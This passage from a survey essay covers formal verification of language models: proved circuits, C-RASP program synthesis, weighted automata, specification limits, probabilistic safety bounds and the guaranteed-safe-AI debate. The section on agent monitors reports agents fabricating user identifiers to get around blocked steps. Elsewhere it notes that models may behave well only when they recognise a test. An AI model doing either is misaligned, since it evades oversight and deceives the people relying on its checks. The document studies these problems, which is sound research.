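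Developers could combine this degree of sparsity with ternary weights. Narodytska and colleagues' digit classifier, in which about 95% of the weights are zero, shows that sparse ternary networks can work on a small scale. But these studies don't compare a sparse ternary transformer with a sparse decimal one. Limiting the remaining weights to −1 and +1 might make each connection easier to read, but it might also make the circuits longer, because larger weights would have to be built from several connections.

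### A proved circuit in a GPT-2-sized model

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits on examples. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used a solver to try to prove statements about circuits. The main task was again to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and the largest model was about the size of GPT-2 small.

Somani first tried to find an exact circuit inside the trained model, testing each candidate on prompts not used to choose it. A circuit with 17 connections got 511 of 512 new prompts right. For a similar task with square and curly brackets, two successive circuits got 247 and then 255 of 256 right. A later one got all 512 of 512 right, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads. The two tasks are nearly the same, so the difference probably comes from how this model happened to distribute the computation among its components.

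Somani then built a circuit that would be easy to check. The model already used simpler substitutes for softmax and the usual feed-forward function. Somani removed all 25 normalization steps through further training, which raised the prediction error slightly, from about 3.197 to 3.206. Somani then replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose tokens by identity and position, and trained only how the programs' results entered the rest of the calculation.

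One of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections, leading from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, from there to the programmed head, and from the head to the output scores. Somani proved four properties of it for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts:

- It always chooses the same quotation mark as a simple reference program.
- Changes to the prompt that should not matter never affect the choice.
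- Each connection is necessary for some of the prompts.
- Changing every final activation by up to 0.01 never affects the choice.

The whole check took 67 seconds. Somani acknowledges that running all 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare the circuit's choices with the reference program's. The proof adds more for the last property, which covers infinitely many small changes that could not all be tested individually.

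These results apply to the rebuilt model, not the original. They compare the scores of only two tokens, so a third token might still score higher. They also assume exact arithmetic. The solver found a counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts, a short artificial input, so the circuit isn't correct in general. How far such a result can be trusted therefore depends on the property and prompts chosen.

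The model can also close quotations without this circuit. Before the programs were inserted, switching off both selected heads left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct. A reviewer who read only the extracted program would miss this other method.

Somani also tested a readable program as a candidate explanation of one of Gao and colleagues' circuits. The program matched the circuit on every example used to choose it, but the solver found that they disagreed on the input `!"!`, where the program chose a double quotation mark and the circuit chose a single one. Solvers can therefore help with extraction by finding errors in candidate programs, even when they can't handle the whole model.

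Ternary weights would probably have made little difference to this work. The main obstacles were normalization, the products of queries and keys, and the way the model spread a task over many heads. In a small model, Somani needed about 113,000 solver conditions per connection with normalization and 66,000 without it. The number was about 31,000 after programs replaced the attention heads. These reductions came from removing operations that ternary weights would not remove.

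### Programs learned from examples

Another approach is to write the program in a language designed to match what transformers can compute. In one such language, C-RASP, a program consists of rules that apply at every position of a text. A rule can count how many positions so far meet a condition, compare two counts, or combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

For example, a short C-RASP program can check whether brackets are balanced. It counts the opening and closing brackets so far and records a violation wherever the closing ones are ahead. It accepts a text if the two counts are equal at the end and no violation has occurred. On the text "[ ] ] [", it works like this:

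| Symbol | Opening so far | Closing so far | Violation here | Balanced so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| ] | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| ] | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
| [ | 2 | 2 | no | no |

The final counts are equal, but the program rejects the text because of the violation at the third symbol.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic way to check such programs. The method translates the programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems that already has good verification tools. These tools can then try to prove that two programs accept exactly the same texts, of any length, or find a text on which they differ. The general problem is undecidable, so no method can settle every case.

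The group also developed a search that finds C-RASP programs automatically. It starts with one program, makes small random changes and favors those that classify more examples correctly or make the program simpler. Given 1,000 examples for each of 18 test languages, the search found a program with perfect accuracy for 13. It also found a simpler equivalent of a given program for 15 of the 18 within five minutes, and the verification tool proved each equivalence.

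The test languages are simple patterns, such as "more a's than b's", and the programs do not come from a trained transformer. Jiang and colleagues point out that known translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealized transformers. Someone could instead label the examples with a language model's answers. But a program that matched all those answers could still differ from the model on other texts. The verification tool couldn't rule this out, because it only compares one program with another.

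Binarized neurons and C-RASP programs both count, but a neuron counts its inputs rather than positions in a text, so the similarity does not mean that ternary weights suit C-RASP. Ternary weights would not make the search easier either, because it does not use a model's weights. They could help only if someone found a translation from trained transformers to C-RASP that used them.

### Transformers as weighted automata

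*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to translate a transformer into a weighted automaton, which is a finite automaton with a number attached to each move between states. For a given text, the automaton multiplies the numbers along each possible path and adds up the results. The total can represent, for example, the text's probability.

The translation covers a transformer with a single attention layer. Agarwal and colleagues first rewrite attention as two running totals, one of the attention weights and one of the weighted values. They then build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each cell contains the model's output for that beginning followed by that ending. If every row is a combination of the same r patterns, an automaton with r states can reproduce the model exactly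 for texts up to a chosen length. Otherwise the automaton approximates the model, with a bound on the error.

The table quickly becomes too large. With two symbols, and beginnings and endings of up to ten symbols each, it has 2,047 rows and about 4.2 million cells. With BitNet's vocabulary and a limit of two tokens, it would have 16 billion rows and about 2.7 × 10²⁰ cells. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this growth has kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

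The resulting automaton would be hard to read even if someone could build it. For each token, it needs a number for every pair of states. With 100 states and BitNet's vocabulary, it would need about 1.28 billion numbers, slightly more than BitNet has non-zero weights. For deeper transformers, the worst-case theorems suggest that an exact automaton could need far more states.

Ternary weights would not shrink the table, because its size depends only on vocabulary size and text length. They could help if they reduced the number of patterns needed to build the rows, but Agarwal and colleagues give no reason to expect this.

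## What property a language model could be checked against

Even if a solver could handle all the arithmetic in a language model, someone would still have to specify what it should prove. The fourth premise is that someone can write down an exact condition that makes a model safer. Such conditions exist, but they cover only narrow parts of safety. Nobody knows how to write down the broader ones, and ternary weights can't help because a specification describes a model's text, not its weights.

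### Why "never deceives" is hard to formalize

A robustness query about an image classifier is exact, and there is good reason to think that a slightly different picture should get the same answer. That reasoning does not apply to text, where adding one word can turn dangerous advice ("Mix these two cleaners") into a warning ("Never mix these two cleaners").

To verify that a model never helps anyone build a weapon, a solver needs a rule that classifies every possible pair of prompt and reply as allowed or forbidden. The text alone is often not enough to decide. The same paragraph about fertilizer can help a farmer or a bomb maker, and several individually harmless replies can be dangerous in combination. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) distinguish between specifications about a system's outputs and specifications about the outcomes. A rule about outcomes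 needs a mathematical model of the world that predicts what happens after the reply. It also needs formal definitions of harm and of causing harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalize in general.

A "never deceives" rule would also have to refer to what the model "thinks" as well as what it writes, because to deceive is to make someone believe what you think is false. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use a simpler condition, calling a system safe if it never makes a false claim. They prove that, under their definitions, a system that is safe and that people trust to be safe cannot also match or exceed human ability on everything. Even this simpler condition depends on more than the token sequence, since "The museum is open today" can be true on Tuesday and false on Monday. True claims can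 also mislead. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), gives the example of a genuine photograph shown out of context.

Researchers often use an automatic judge, such as a classifier that scores how toxic a text is. The property "every reply scores below 0.5" is exact because the classifier is a program. But a model proven to satisfy it could still produce toxic replies that the classifier fails to recognize.

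### Too many prompts to try

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different prompts of exactly 20 tokens is

$$100{,}000^{20} = (10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}.$$

A computer that tried 10¹⁸ prompts per second would need 10⁸² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

Choosing the test prompts cleverly doesn't solve this. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a sound verifier that sees only a model's answers needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of permitted prompts. Suppose it has tried every prompt but one and found no violation. The model may still misbehave on the remaining prompt, so the verifier can't approve the model until it has tried that one too.

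Random testing can put an upper bound on the share of bad prompts. If three million randomly drawn prompts cause no violation, that share is below one in a million with about 95% confidence. But out of 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts, this bound still allows nearly 10⁹⁴ bad ones, any of which would be enough for an attacker.

A proof therefore has to use structure, either in the set of prompts or inside the network. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show this on a small network that checks 16-digit card numbers. The Luhn checksum, which catches typing errors, turns each digit into a number from 0 to 9 and requires the total to be a multiple of ten. There are 10¹⁶ possible inputs but only 145 possible totals, from 0 to 144. The proof tracks these totals and takes a tenth of a second. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for a large language model.

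### Properties with exact definitions

An output format is easy to specify. For example, a developer might require every reply to be valid JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. A proof would assure a company that its other software can read the replies, but a correctly formatted reply can still contain a command to delete a database. Developers also don't need a proof to guarantee the format, because the software that picks the tokens can block any that would break it.

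Checking that a model never outputs a forbidden string is closer to checking that it is safe. The specification might be that no prompt on a given list makes the model output a particular password. That proof would be useful to the password's owner, but it would not rule out the same password written backwards or with spaces between the letters, and it would not cover prompts outside the list. Covering all prompts up to a certain length brings back the hard cases that Feng and Stiller identified.

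Token-substitution robustness adapts the image query to text. For example, a spam filter's classification of a message must stay the same when someone replaces words with synonyms from a fixed list. If each word in a 20-word message has five synonyms, there are 6²⁰ (about 3.7 × 10¹⁵) versions to cover. A proof would show that attackers can't evade the filter by using those synonyms, but not that the original classification was correct. Similarly, a model that gives bomb-making instructions in reply to every version of a request would satisfy the property.

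Equivalence requires two models to behave identically. This would be useful after exporting or compressing a model, because a proof about one version would then hold for the other. However, the new version would also have any faults the original had. A model converted to low-bit weights is very unlikely to pass, since even its benchmark scores differ from the original's.

A weaker requirement is that the two models produce nearly the same distribution of texts. Agarwal and colleagues designed a statistical test of whether a model's distribution is close to that of a weighted automaton. The test measures distance by summing the differences in probability over all texts. At a distance of 0.002, the probability of a set of texts can still differ by up to 0.001, so one model could produce a disastrous reply once in a thousand times while the other never does.

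### Bounds on how often a model breaks a rule

A limit on how often a model breaks a rule is a weaker guarantee than "never", but it is easier to prove. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates such limits for the replies to a single prompt. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The program starts with an empty reply and repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished one. When a reply is complete, a checker tests whether it obeys the rule. Suppose the replies found to obey the rule have a total probability of 0.70, those found to break it have a total of 0.15, and the remaining 0.15 is unexplored. The chance of an acceptable reply is then between 0.70 and 0.85.

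Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three rules. The models must not output any of 3,294 e-mail addresses from a public archive, write code that matches a list of insecure patterns, or write text that a classifier scores as toxic. For each rule, they used 300 prompts that combined an ordinary request with instructions meant to provoke a violation. They called a prompt risky if they could prove that the chance of an acceptable reply was below 90%, and safe if they could prove that it was at least 90%.

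| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On toxicity, the method identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a comparable method that draws replies at random, while using less than a quarter of the computation. Each prompt took about two minutes.

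"Safe" is a generous label here, because a safe prompt may produce a toxic reply up to one time in ten. A much stricter threshold would be hard to reach. For Qwen3-4B, the model with the most safe prompts on toxicity, possible replies holding an average of 22% of the probability were still unexplored at the end. The replies were also at most 32 tokens long, and the number of possible replies grows quickly with length.

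The group also estimated the share of risky prompts in the larger collection they had drawn the 300 from. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the e-mail test were risky for every model. This is useful evidence that the models are unsafe under that kind of attack, but the estimate doesn't cover other kinds of prompts.

The method uses only a model's output probabilities, not its weights, so it would work the same way on BitNet as on a 16-bit model.

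### Translating requirements into formal statements

People usually state requirements in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into a formal one. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behavior in agents, which are language models that act through software tools or robots. They call specification the bottleneck. In one benchmark, models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language called PDDL. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do much better, and Dantas and colleagues give this evidence their lowest grade for certainty.

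A formula can mistranslate a requirement and still look reasonable. Suppose users must log in before they see any data, but the formula only requires that every user who sees data logs in at some point. An agent that shows the data first and makes users log in afterwards violates the requirement, but a verifier would correctly prove that it satisfies the formula.

None of the approaches in the review was sound, complete and scalable at once, let alone also faithful to the intended meaning and able to keep the agent useful. Checking a workflow in advance can give a sound guarantee, and one tool does so in under a second for workflows with up to 5,000 nodes. But this method needs the whole workflow beforehand, and most agents plan as they go. Monitors that check each action as it happens work with any plan, but they check only one or a few steps ahead. The systems that had verified plans could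 handle 5 to 30 actions.

The choice of property also matters when a monitor checks an agent's actions. In one study, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked a step, the agents often made up user identifiers to get around the block. The study used only two fairly small models, and nobody has repeated it. Another system had better results by steering the model towards a permitted action instead of just blocking the forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

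### Networks written to meet a specification

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid the translation problem by choosing tasks that already have exact definitions, such as finding the day of the week for a date. A language model reads a description of the task and writes a short program that sets every weight of a small network, without any training. The group proved that 12 of 15 such networks are exact on every input in a stated range. One of them checks whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid, and the proof covers all 9⁸¹ (about 2 × 10⁷⁷) ways to fill the grid.

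They then had Claude Opus 5.5 write networks for 30 new specifications and proved that 25 of the first attempts were exact. The other five, which calculate taxes, were within 11 cents of the right amount at every whole dollar of income up to $2 million.

These proofs reveal errors that testing can miss. A network that finds shortest paths passed every test on graphs with up to 200 nodes, but the proof shows it fails at distances above 4,096. The group also deliberately changed single weights in its networks. Random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that caused errors, while the exact checks classified every change correctly.

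This is the best evidence that simple weights can help verification. The networks mostly use small whole numbers and short binary fractions, so it is easy to show that rounding does no harm. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues also credit the networks' orderly design, which keeps the number of cases small. A trained ternary model has simple weights but lacks that design.

They did not certify a transformer or any task that lacks an exact definition. When a task has an exact definition, an ordinary program is usually simpler than a network. The proof also shows only that the network meets the specification, so a network that applies an outdated tax schedule would pass if the specification contained the same schedule.

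### The debate over provable AI safety

Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. They argue that powerful AI systems need guarantees that testing can't provide. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model could also behave well only because it recognizes the test. They compare the situation with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

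*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Ammann, a co-author of that proposal, explains that the verifier can check an AI system's output before it takes effect. For example, if an AI system suggested settings for a power grid, the verifier would check that they keep the grid stable. This doesn't require a proof about the AI system's weights, so low-bit weights would make little difference.

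It also answers one of the objections that Hatfield-Dodds, the developer of a widely used software-testing tool, raises in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that a proof that treats floating-point numbers as real numbers is irrelevant to the actual model. The other objections are harder to avoid. A world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that it matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather study specific threats directly.

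Dickson makes a similar point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified its landing software, but they had no proof that it would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions. Ammann replies that a world model can be reliable without being exact. It might guarantee that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can also compare the model with reality and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge.

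The two sides disagree most clearly about DNA synthesis. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating entire human bodies for years. Ammann suggests a simpler, cautious test that rejects a sequence if any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that it is beyond current science. A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that the original proposal included a narrower goal, a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This is much like forbidding a string, and it also gives no protection against anything that isn't on the list.

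Dickson and Ammann largely agree about chatbots. Dickson does not expect any chatbot to come with a proof that it will never misinform. Ammann supports formal guarantees but also considers the approach unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Ammann sees better prospects in areas with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains. This concession matters a great deal for the low-bit argument, since chatbots are one of the main uses of language models.

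Dickson also doubts that users could tell whether a proof applies to the system they are using, especially over the internet. Ammann's answer is to combine cryptographic authentication with trusted hardware, which could link a proof to a particular model but would not improve the specification.

Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it could help much with world models and specifications. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on all three since 2024. In May 2026, Ammann announced in *Safeguarded AI* that the program was changing direction. AI had advanced faster than expected, and an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely. The program now concentrates on tools that let AI agents produce verified software and infrastructure, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann writes that as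 AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check carefully.
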